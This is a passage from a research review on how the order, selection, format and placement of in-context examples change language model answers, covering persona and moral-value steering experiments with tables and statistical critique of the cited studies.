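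Recency bias should favour the last label in every model, but it could still produce different rankings in different models. The pattern that scores best also depends on which label a model favours without any examples. A model that leans towards "Positive" may do best when a negative example comes last, and the reverse may hold for a model that leans towards "Negative".

### Larger models and the room for error

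Lu and colleagues' results also show how order effects change with model size. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points. Each standard deviation covers several sets of examples, so some of the spread comes from the choice of examples rather than their order. The last column gives the average standard deviation across all eleven tasks.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective sentences | Average spread, eleven tasks |
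|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 2.4 |

The largest model had the smallest spread on average, and its spread on film reviews was close to zero. But on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, its spread was larger than that of the 2.7-billion-parameter version. The smallest GPT-2 had a spread of only 0.7 points on that task because it was guessing under every order. A small spread can therefore mean either that a model does a task well or that it can't do the task at all. Order can matter most when a model's ability is between these extremes.

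Most models are now instruction-tuned, many write out their reasoning before they answer, and prompts can hold thousands of examples instead of a handful. Order effects are typically smaller in newer experiments than in the well-known early papers, but they haven't gone away.

### Order compared with selection

Li and colleagues used a grid of ten example sets and ten orders to separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples were chosen. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. Each score in the grid came from 500 test questions. Of the seven datasets, four involved sorting news articles or encyclopedia entries into categories, one was the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and two were collections of maths problems.

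On average, the standard deviation was 0.0197 across orders and 0.0225 across sets of examples, or roughly 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues divide the second figure by the first:

r = selection sensitivity / order sensitivity

An r above 1 means changing the examples moved the score more than reordering them did. The overall averages give an r of 1.14. The table shows seven of the fifteen models, with spreads in percentage points.

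| Model | Order | Selection | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |

These seven include the lowest and highest values of r, 0.85 and 1.67. GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive to ordering relative to its sensitivity to selection. Li and colleagues remark that it seems to be the most sensitive to ordering of all the models, but three others had a larger spread across orders.

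On a test of 500 questions, a standard deviation of 0.0197 is about ten questions. Two orders picked at random would typically differ by about 14 questions, and the best and worst of ten orders by about 30, if the scores follow a bell curve. These are net differences, so the number of answers that change may be much larger, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

An r close to 1 is harder to interpret than it looks. Each score in the grid has several parts:

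score = overall average + set effect + shuffle effect + joint effect

The joint effect is whatever is specific to one set in one order, and it includes any chance variation between runs. Reordering a set changes the shuffle effect and the joint effect, while replacing the set changes the set effect and the joint effect. Because the joint effect contributes to both spreads, r is close to 1 whenever that effect is large. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for the shuffle effect, 2 for the set effect and 3 for the joint effect. Then r = √(4 + 9) / √(1 + 9), which is also 1.14, even though the set effect varies twice as much as the shuffle effect.

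Much of the joint effect may be an effect of order, because the same shuffle puts different examples next to each other in each set. If so, Li and colleagues' measure of selection includes some of the effect of order, and their comparison understates how much order matters. But they did not repeat any prompt with the order unchanged, so some of the joint effect could be random variation in the answers, which would inflate both spreads and bring r closer to 1.

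Order sensitivity also varies widely between tasks, so a model's average is a poor guide to any particular task. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an order spread of 8.8 points on DBPedia, which asks for the category of an encyclopedia entry, but only about 1 point on four of the other datasets. Its average accuracy on DBPedia was 33%, about half that of the version with 1 billion parameters, so the model had a problem there beyond ordinary order sensitivity. Some orders largely fixed it, and the best of 128 raised accuracy to 64%. GPT-5-nano had an order spread of 6.1 points on DBPedia and about 1 point on school maths problems.

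Within the Qwen2.5 family, the order spread fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, and Gemma-2 showed a similar decline. The average r was 1.09 on the classification datasets, which here include MMLU, and 1.46 on the maths problems, so the choice of examples mattered more relative to their order on the maths problems. Li and colleagues also found that the best orders for one set of maths problems did no better than average on another.

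### More examples

Early results didn't show order mattering less as examples accumulate, though one might expect this if each example contributes a little evidence. Zhao and colleagues still found a large spread in accuracy across prompts with 16 examples. Lu and colleagues found that adding examples to GPT-2 prompts raised accuracy, but the spread across orders stayed large and sometimes grew.

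Order affects classification less when the prompt contains hundreds of examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested this on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels, mostly using models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the examples are reordered, averaged over three random reshuffles. On every dataset, the flip rate with 1,000 examples was less than half the rate with 10.

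The choice of examples also mattered less as their number grew. On a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 types, picking examples that resembled the test question beat picking them at random by 51.5 percentage points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model relies mainly on examples that resemble the question. A prompt with 1,000 random examples is likely to contain a close match. In support, they found that accuracy barely fell when the model used only nearby parts of the prompt to process each example, as long as it could still use all the examples to process the question.

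Random reshuffling almost never produces an extreme order, though, such as one sorted by label. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped the examples by label, accuracy on the dataset with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples in the prompt. With few examples, sorting did little harm, since most labels appeared only once or twice. A low flip rate across random orders therefore doesn't show that a sorted order is safe. Someone who writes all the "Yes" examples first and then all the "No" examples has sorted them unintentionally, although the damage with two labels could be quite different from the damage with 151.

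*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found a different pattern on reasoning tasks, where each example includes a worked solution as well as an answer. Its main experiments compared five random orders of the same examples. The spread in results across orders stayed low on classification tasks, but on maths problems and questions about detective novels it grew as the number of examples rose towards 128. The paper's explanation is that a model learns a method from the solutions as it reads them, so their order matters, like the order of chapters in a textbook.

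A second experiment, which used fresh examples, supports a weaker conclusion. The table gives standard deviations across five orderings of the examples, in percentage points, for prompts with the dataset's own solutions. The last column covers prompts with 128 examples in the first two rows and 90 in the other two.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
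| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth, and Qwen3-14B stays below 1 point throughout. Five orders also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, enough to explain most of the changes within a row. The safer reading is that adding examples doesn't reliably reduce order sensitivity on reasoning tasks the way it does on classification tasks.

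The choice of examples can also affect order sensitivity, and a set that a model handles badly can make it look far more sensitive than it is with a different set. Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest spread in the table. When the researchers replaced the dataset's geometry solutions with ones the model had generated, its spread fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points and its accuracy rose, even though the generated solutions had wrong final answers. The model may have made better use of solutions in its own style.

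It isn't obvious which of these patterns value steering should follow. A persona prompt made of short statements with yes or no answers resembles a classification task, while one whose examples explain why tradition should outweigh personal choice is more like the maths problems.

### Experiments that found little effect

Several experiments found that order made little difference. Kim tested Llama-2-7B on all 24 orders of four examples that paired names with sports. In every order, the model gave between 90.7% and 99.4% of its probability to words in the right category. This shows that the model consistently favored naming a sport, but not that it favored the right one. Similarly, a model can answer "Yes" or "No" to Omar's question without having picked up the steerer's values. Kim also made these measurements while copying internal activity from one prompt into another, so they don't directly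 test ordinary prompting.

Kim also compared types of task and found that recency effects were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge, such as arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers. This would make sense if a strong prior outweighs small changes in the evidence from examples, but the comparison covered only eight types of task.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) presents a method for predicting a model's performance from the examples in its prompt. The method ignores their order because, on text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation across orders was only about 11% of the average loss. This simplification is reasonable for predicting averages, but according to the paper, order should matter more in maths with worked reasoning.

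Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *D.Va*, also found that order had almost no effect. They chose eight examples separately for each test question and compared three ways of ordering them. Average accuracy over eight datasets was as follows.

| Model | Best-rated example first | Random order | Best-rated example last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.68% | 68.89% | 69.32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.19% | 75.27% | 75.42% |

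The differences are at most 0.64 points, and both models did slightly better with the best-rated example last. Careful selection may well make order less important. However, this kind of test is bad at detecting order effects, because each question has its own examples in their own order, so the orders push the model in different directions and their effects largely cancel out. If all the questions shared one prompt, an order that pushed the model towards "Negative" would do so on every question and lower the total score.

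If reshuffling changes one answer in ten on a test of 2,000 questions, with gains and losses equally likely, 200 answers change but the net change in the score is typically only about 14 questions, or 0.7 points. Averaging over eight such tests reduces it to about 0.25 points. A difference of a few tenths of a point is therefore compatible with many changed answers. So is Bertsch and colleagues' finding that shuffling examples picked for each question made no significant difference to accuracy.

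In experiments with images, changing the order of the examples has had no consistent effect on accuracy. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) trained a program to pick eight example images in sequence, then shuffled its picks before showing them to Gemma 3, a model from Google. Shuffling reduced the average error in rating facial attractiveness from 0.67 to 0.53 and the error in estimating age from 7.05 to 6.51 years. The error in rating image quality rose from 0.51 to 0.59 for ordinary photographs and stayed at 0.82 for artificially distorted images. The paper calls the results with and without shuffling "nearly identical", but the error changed by up to about a fifth, so they don't show that order had no effect. They do support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the program had learned to choose a good set of examples rather than a good sequence.

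The clearest case of an average hiding order effects comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). Rearranging twelve demonstrations left the average margin in favour of the right answer unchanged, but on half of the individual prompts the margin moved by more than one nat (one unit of log-odds). A change that large multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7, enough to lower an answer's probability from 62% to 38%.

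The paper traces the result to two groups of components inside the model. One group processes the examples and gives more weight to later ones. The other, which the paper calls brakes, counteracts this. When the researchers disabled 24 of the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last. A model can therefore show no recency bias on average because the two effects cancel out, but they may not cancel out on a given prompt.

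### Newer models and reasoning models

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in late 2026. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* comes closest. It tested gpt-5.2 with the same examples in two deliberately chosen orders, one that moved gradually from each problem to the next and one that made abrupt turns. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and order | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
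|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, gradual | 80.37 | 78.29 | 76.83 | 75.11 |
| Geometry, abrupt | 72.65 | 73.90 | 76.33 | 74.53 |
| Number theory, gradual | 88.15 | 91.48 | 88.70 | 91.30 |
| Number theory, abrupt | 85.74 | 89.63 | 86.48 | 88.15 |

The geometry scores differ by 7.7 points with 16 examples but by only 0.6 with 128. On number theory, the gap is between 2 and 3 points in most cases and does not appear to shrink as examples are added. The researchers designed one of the orders to be bad, so these gaps are probably larger than the gap between two random orders. The table also gives only one score for each order, with no repeated runs to show how much gpt-5.2's answers vary by chance. Still, the gradual order scored higher in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if order had no effect on this model.

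The evidence so far doesn't establish that models that write out their reasoning are less sensitive to order, even though they can go back over all the examples before answering. In Li and colleagues' grid, the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger reasoning model's output) had order spreads of 3.6 and 2.9 points, while ordinary Qwen2.5 models of about the same size had spreads of 1.3 and 1.2. The distilled models were also much less accurate on several of the classification tasks, so part of the difference may come from a poor fit to those tasks rather than from reasoning. In the many-shot experiments, the Qwen3 reasoning models had small spreads on number theory, but the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B also had fairly small spreads on geometry.

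The larger GPT-3 was steadier than the smaller one on most of these tasks, and in several newer families the larger models were also steadier than the smaller ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect stronger models to be steadier here. But some of that steadiness comes from getting the answers right, because high scores limit the flip rate. Sorting film reviews or solving school maths problems will reveal little about order sensitivity in a model that almost never gets them wrong.

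Greater ability may not help in the same way with Omar's question. A more capable model may identify the intended value more reliably because it understands the wedding, funeral and farm examples better. But it can't rely on already knowing the right answer, as it can with a film review.

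## Experiments that change the format and placement of examples

Anyone who steers with examples also has to choose how to separate the examples, how to label each answer, and where in the prompt to put the block. The table shows some of the changes researchers have tested, applied to the prompt about Omar's bakery.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Separator between examples | A line break | The character "#" |
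| Label before the answer | "Answer: Yes" | "ANSWER - Yes" |
| Wording of the question | "Should he take over the bakery?" | "Is taking over the bakery what he should do?" |
| Place of the block | Before Omar's question | After it |
| Style of the example answers | "Yes" | "Yes. Here are three reasons…" |

The first four changes do not alter the examples' meaning. A change of style is harder to classify, because an answer that gives reasons contains information that a plain "Yes" lacks.

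### Separators and labels

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats. A format consists of fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a label. The grammar can change the capitalization of a field's name, the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, but not the name's wording, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the team kept the same examples in the same order across formats, so neither the choice of examples nor their order could explain a difference in scores.

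The spread is the score under the best format minus the score under the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The paper is better known for its largest spread, 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median is a better guide to what a user should expect. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, instruction tuning and five examples instead of one did not remove the effect.

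Testing ten formats can easily miss the worst one, just as testing ten random orders can. To search more widely with a manageable number of evaluations, Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread. It tries each format on a small batch of questions, then divides its evaluations equally between the formats that look best and those that look worst. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats per task, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. As with order, a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

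In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator between examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 45.6 for GPT-4o. Larger size did little to reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion version.

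GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It scored only 33.0% when a question mark separated the examples, and that one result accounts for more than half of the variance. Few people would put a question mark between two finished examples. Part of the problem may be that models fail to detect where one example ends, since naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

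### Where the examples go

A prompt for a chat model usually consists of a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user message, which contains the question. Cobbina and Zhou moved an unchanged block of five examples between four places in these two parts. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including classification, school maths and summarization. The table shows their results on MMLU, averaged over the models.

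| Place of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user message (the usual place) | 68.7% |
| End of the user message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that examples at the start of the prompt give the most accurate and stable answers. Their statistical tests on MMLU support a weaker claim, that examples should come before the question. The three positions before the question did not differ significantly from one another, and all three were significantly better than the position after it.

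It makes sense that the model did badly when the examples came after the question. In a causal language model, the question's tokens can't draw on later examples. The model also has to answer right after reading a finished example, with the actual question further back.

Many answers again changed in ways that accuracy does not measure. Moving the block of examples changed up to 45.5% of the answers that Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model gave when sorting news articles. Answers also changed when the examples moved but stayed ahead of the question. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under 10% from the 70-billion-parameter version.

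The best position for the examples varied by model and task. The smallest Qwen model did best on most tasks with the examples in the system prompt, while the largest Llama model usually did best with them at the start of the user message. On school maths problems, the same Llama model did far better with the examples after the question than at the start of the system prompt.

The maths results are hard to trust, though. With the examples in the usual place, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen got 56% of the problems right. After one of the moves it got 42% right, but it was right both times on only 17.5% of the problems. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 23.5% (0.56 × 0.42). So a problem the model solved under one layout was less likely than average to be solved under the other. Arithmetic ability can't easily explain that, but a scoring program that misses correct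 answers in some layouts could.

Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes for the effects of placement. The causal mask gives earlier tokens more influence, and instruction-tuning texts tend to have examples in fixed places, which could explain why the best place varies from model to model. Their experiments don't separate the effects of these two causes.

### The style of an example

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, studied how the style of an example affects ratings of a model's helpfulness and safety. A base model answered a set of questions without examples and then with one example in the prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The average change in a rating is the example's "value impact" on that quality:

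value impact = average of (rating with the example − rating without it)

The team picked 20 examples with a high value impact from a collection of responses to harmful requests. In one original example, the user asks for insults to destroy a classmate's reputation, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to a teacher. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in several styles.

| Style of the example answer | Change in safety rating | Change in helpfulness rating |
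|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.93 | +0.45 |
| Refusal, then a reason, then guidance | +2.19 | +0.51 |
| Introduction, bullet points and summary | +0.04 | +0.68 |
| Longer | +0.11 | +0.70 |
| Conversational | +0.29 | +0.67 |
| Last three styles combined | +0.31 | +0.74 |

GPT-4o may have changed the content of the examples as well as their format. A refusal rewritten as an introduction, a list and a summary can easily become a list of tips with no refusal in it. Hua, Qu and colleagues treat content as fixed in their analysis, which seems too generous. If it was fixed, adding bullet points wiped out nearly all of an example's effect on safety. Another of their results also suggests that the combined style isn't bad for safety in itself. When they searched for the best sets of three examples, one set that included a safety example in the combined style still raised the safety rating by 1.96.

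The ratings may also reflect style, because a model tends to imitate the style of its examples and GPT-4o may rate some styles higher than others. On a benchmark of everyday requests, Mistral-7B scored 4.56 with the team's best set of examples and 4.34 with a well-known hand-written set. Its answers with the team's set were also much longer, averaging 277 words against 197, and earlier research found that model judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

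In the final tests, including a safety example affected Llama-2-7B's safety rating much more than the style of that example did, although the comparison is rough. The model was rated 2.81 with three examples of ordinary helpful answers. The rating rose to 4.17 with two such examples and one safety example in the combined style, and to 4.45 with a similar set whose safety example was in the refusal style.

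### Presentation and moral verdicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether presentation changes moral verdicts, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the study measures how stable the verdicts are but does not test the stability of steering by example.

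| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits to irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The researchers also ran the original prompt three times, and the three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases. The small edits therefore had no clear effect beyond chance, but moving the instructions did.

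That move is the cleanest test because it leaves every word of the dilemma and the instructions unchanged. Changing the point of view is more debatable, since someone might reasonably judge a person's own account differently from an outsider's. The remarks, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", add information that could matter.

Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, each on 100 dilemmas. Yet GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, with matching verdicts in 96.1% of cases. A model can therefore look reliable when a prompt is repeated, even though a small change of layout would alter many of its answers.

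The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. Edits to the story changed 54% of verdicts that had originally blamed no one, but only 8.9% of those that had blamed the other party. Changing the presentation was also more likely to change a model's verdict on dilemmas where its answers varied between repeated runs. This fits the earlier arithmetic about the transition point, where a small influence is enough to change an answer.

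Changes to the instructions also pushed verdicts in the narrator's favor, with 1,715 switching from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 395 switching the other way. Much of this shift came from removing the instructions, which made models more supportive and less willing to judge. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

Steering should remove a model's sensitivity to where the instructions are placed but keep its sensitivity to morally relevant facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that could matter morally, such as whether the hostages in a kidnapping were strangers or the decision-maker's family. They asked each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers so that effects of presentation would largely cancel out. Across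 22 models, most of these changes made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. People in a small survey shifted by 8 to 12 points.

### How much of this is an artefact of scoring?

Many benchmark programs accept only an exact string as correct. Others compare the probabilities of the letters A to D without letting the model write anything. In either case, a new format can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently and lose the point. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this scoring problem accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier papers.

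One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. It scored the answers in the usual ways, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With the model judge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores across templates on school science questions fell from 28 points to 0.5. On the same questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a maths benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent answers, sensitivity to the template was low under both methods.

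The objection weakens some of the most dramatic results. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the valid answers, and the spreads were even larger when they required an exact match. A scoring artefact may also explain some of the largest gaps between separators, since a model that scores 79% with one character between its examples can presumably still answer the questions when that character changes.

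But better scoring doesn't remove all of the sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The researchers interpreted this as minimal variation, which is fair for any two templates, because their agreement statistic implies that a random pair disagreed on at most about 9% of questions. But the result changed at least once for more than a quarter of the questions, and these counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

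Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain why a model's answers change when a question is reworded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares seven equivalent wordings of each question with repeated runs of the same wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, it differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% between repeated runs.

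In value steering, how far the objection applies depends on how researchers read the answer. A judge model can recognise that "He should" means "Yes", but if the model being tested switches from "Yes" to "No", more than the phrasing has changed. The same is true of verdicts chosen from a fixed list. If a verdict switched from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions, the model had given a different judgement.

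Some of those verdict changes were smaller, such as from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Across all the changes to the instructions, about half of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was at fault. If the same proportion applied when the instructions were moved, roughly 12% of verdicts would have reversed on that question, compared with the 22.5% that changed in any way.

The objection is stronger when the model answers freely. The 55% flip rate for prompts without instructions depends on a classifier that sorted advice into one of five verdicts. Two people who did the same task agreed on only 66% of responses, though they agreed on 89% when they just had to decide whether the response blamed the narrator. About a fifth of the free responses to unedited dilemmas gave no verdict at all. Part of the 55% therefore comes from the difficulty of sorting responses and from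 models declining to judge.

It also applies when researchers read probabilities instead of text, as Bigelow and colleagues did in their persona experiments. Suppose a model would normally begin its reply to Omar's question with "It depends", and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01. A program that compares only those two words would record a two-to-one preference for "Yes". If another format reversed the two probabilities, the program would record a flip, although a user would read "It depends" both times. Checking the total probability of the two answers would expose this problem.

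### Consistency in frontier models

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. The best evidence on current frontier models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly every time over repeated tries.

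The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five answered every question correctly at least once in four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than an inability to answer.

The lapses must have clustered in particular questions or families. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would answer four questions correctly on all four tries each only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual pass rate was much higher. Most of the instability in the moral verdicts also came from a minority of cases.

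This result is only indirect evidence about format, because the variants are related questions rather than the same question in a new layout, and the score combines their effect with that of repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues deliberately targeted weak spots by building the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, while 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, include an image, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A text question like Omar's avoids these visual errors.

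## Experiments that steer values and personas with examples

Few researchers have systematically varied the value-laden examples they use to steer a model. Most of them changed which examples they used and paid little attention to order, so the evidence is much better on selection than on order.

### Choosing examples by likelihood ratio

Choi and Li asked which statements best bring out a persona. Bayes' rule suggests an answer. For a target persona φ and a statement x:

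p(φ | x) = p(φ) × p(x | φ) / p(x)

The prior p(φ) is the same whichever statement goes into the prompt, so the best statement is the one with the largest ratio of p(x | φ) to p(x). The logarithm of that ratio gives each statement a score:

δ(x) = log p(x | φ) − log p(x)

A statement scores highly if someone with the persona would be likely to make it and the unsteered model would not. δ is close to the strength of an example in the theory above, except that it compares the target persona with the model's whole mixture of personas rather than with the alternatives.

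The model's own probabilities give p(x) directly. To estimate p(x | φ), Choi and Li fine-tune a copy of the model on statements about the persona, which takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, and use the copy's probabilities. Their method, PICLe, puts the three highest-scoring statements in the prompt, each followed by the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". It selects them by their total score, which doesn't depend on their order.

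Choi and Li tested the method on 99 personas from a collection by the AI company Anthropic, ranging from agreeableness to narcissism. Each persona comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that conflict with it. They kept 300 of the 1,000 for testing and drew examples from the rest. They asked the model whether it would say each test statement, and its score was the share of answers that matched the persona. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

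The table shows a 2024 study's results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, a 2023 model far behind current ones.

| Steering | Answers matching the persona |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| An instruction that names the persona | 53.9% |
| A one-sentence description of the persona | 74.9% |
| Three random examples | 79.7% |
| Three examples the model was least sure how to answer | 69.8% |
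| Three examples the model found most probable | 71.8% |
| Three examples most similar to the test statement | 84.6% |
| Three examples with the highest likelihood ratio | 88.1% |

When the prompt only named the persona, the model did barely better than it would by always giving the same answer. Some names, such as "ends-justify-means", may convey little or trigger a chat model's safety training. Three random examples worked better than either kind of text, but the choice of examples mattered at least as much as having them. Random examples raised the unsteered score by 14.2 percentage points, while the best and worst ways of choosing three examples differed by 18.3 points.

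Neither probability in the likelihood ratio works well alone. Selecting the statements that were most probable under the fine-tuned copy gave 72.1%, about the same as using the original model's probabilities. A possible reason is that the selected statements can be near-duplicates, which add little to one another as evidence. For an interest in literature, the most probable statements under the original model included "Books are an important part of my life" and "Reading is an important part of my life", while selecting by likelihood ratio gave longer statements about imagination, hours of reading and discussing poems.

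The best rule for choosing examples also depended on the model. Choosing the examples that the model was least sure about gave the worst result on Llama-2, but on Vicuna, a model of the same size, it came second with 76.1%, behind the likelihood ratio's 78.6%. The best orders and formats varied by model too.

### Examples that all agree with the persona

Most of these prompts mixed statements that the persona would accept with statements that it would reject, because three random draws from an evenly split pool give a mixture 75% of the time. The answers were correct for both kinds, so a prompt for narcissism might contain a humble remark marked "No". Such an example can be good evidence of the persona for a reader who uses both the statement and the answer.

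The model did much better when Choi and Li drew only on statements that the persona would accept. Random selection rose from 79.7% to 91.5%, beating the likelihood ratio applied to the full pool, and the range across selection rules narrowed from 69.8–88.1% to 87.0–93.1%. Much of the apparent benefit of careful selection therefore came from avoiding a mix of statements the persona would accept and reject.

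The gap between selection rules narrowed partly because scores near 100% have less room to differ. The worst rule made 2.5 times as many errors as the best with the full pool and 1.9 times as many with agreeing statements only, so selection still mattered, but less than before.

Copying "Yes" can't explain the improvement. Half the test statements called for "No", so to score 91.5%, the model must have answered at least 83% of those correctly on average, without having seen any "No" answers in the prompt. The improvement may occur because the text of a statement influences the model more than the short answer after it, and a prompt that rejects a cruel remark still contains the remark.

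The likelihood ratio was also at a disadvantage in the full pool because Choi and Li trained the persona copy on all of the statements, including those the persona would reject. The copy therefore learned how people talk about a topic more than what one side believes. The top score of 93.1% came from a copy trained only on statements the persona would agree with.

Using only agreeing examples helped more than adding more examples. Three agreeing examples gave 91.5%, compared with 87.9% for ten random examples from the full pool. With ten examples, results still varied by 16 points across rules, from 76.3% to 92.3%.

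These ranges show differences between selection rules, and individual sets of examples could differ more. The random rule drew three new examples for every test statement, so its 79.7% figure is an average over almost 30,000 prompts. Someone steering a model normally writes one set and keeps it, and the average doesn't show how badly an unlucky set performs.

Some personas also required a much larger change in the model's output than others. Choi and Li measured how much the examples changed Llama-2's output probabilities, on a scale where zero means no change. With their method, the change was 0.07 for agreeableness, 2.6 for psychopathy and 3.4 for narcissism. Training had already made Llama-2 agreeable, so little change was needed, but for personas far from its default the examples had to overcome a strong prior. The model's confidence did not show whether the examples had worked. With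 random examples, it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, though a fifth of them were wrong.

### One-sided examples in a newer model

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, reacted much less to the mix of examples on a different task. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared ways of prompting models to make moral judgements. One of its datasets, ETHICS, contains short descriptions of everyday acts, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The usual prompt had five examples that included both labels. *ProMoral-Bench* also tested prompts whose examples were all acceptable or all unacceptable.

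| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, examples with answers only | Accuracy, examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Both labels | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Acceptable acts only | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Unacceptable acts only | 94.4% | 94.4% |

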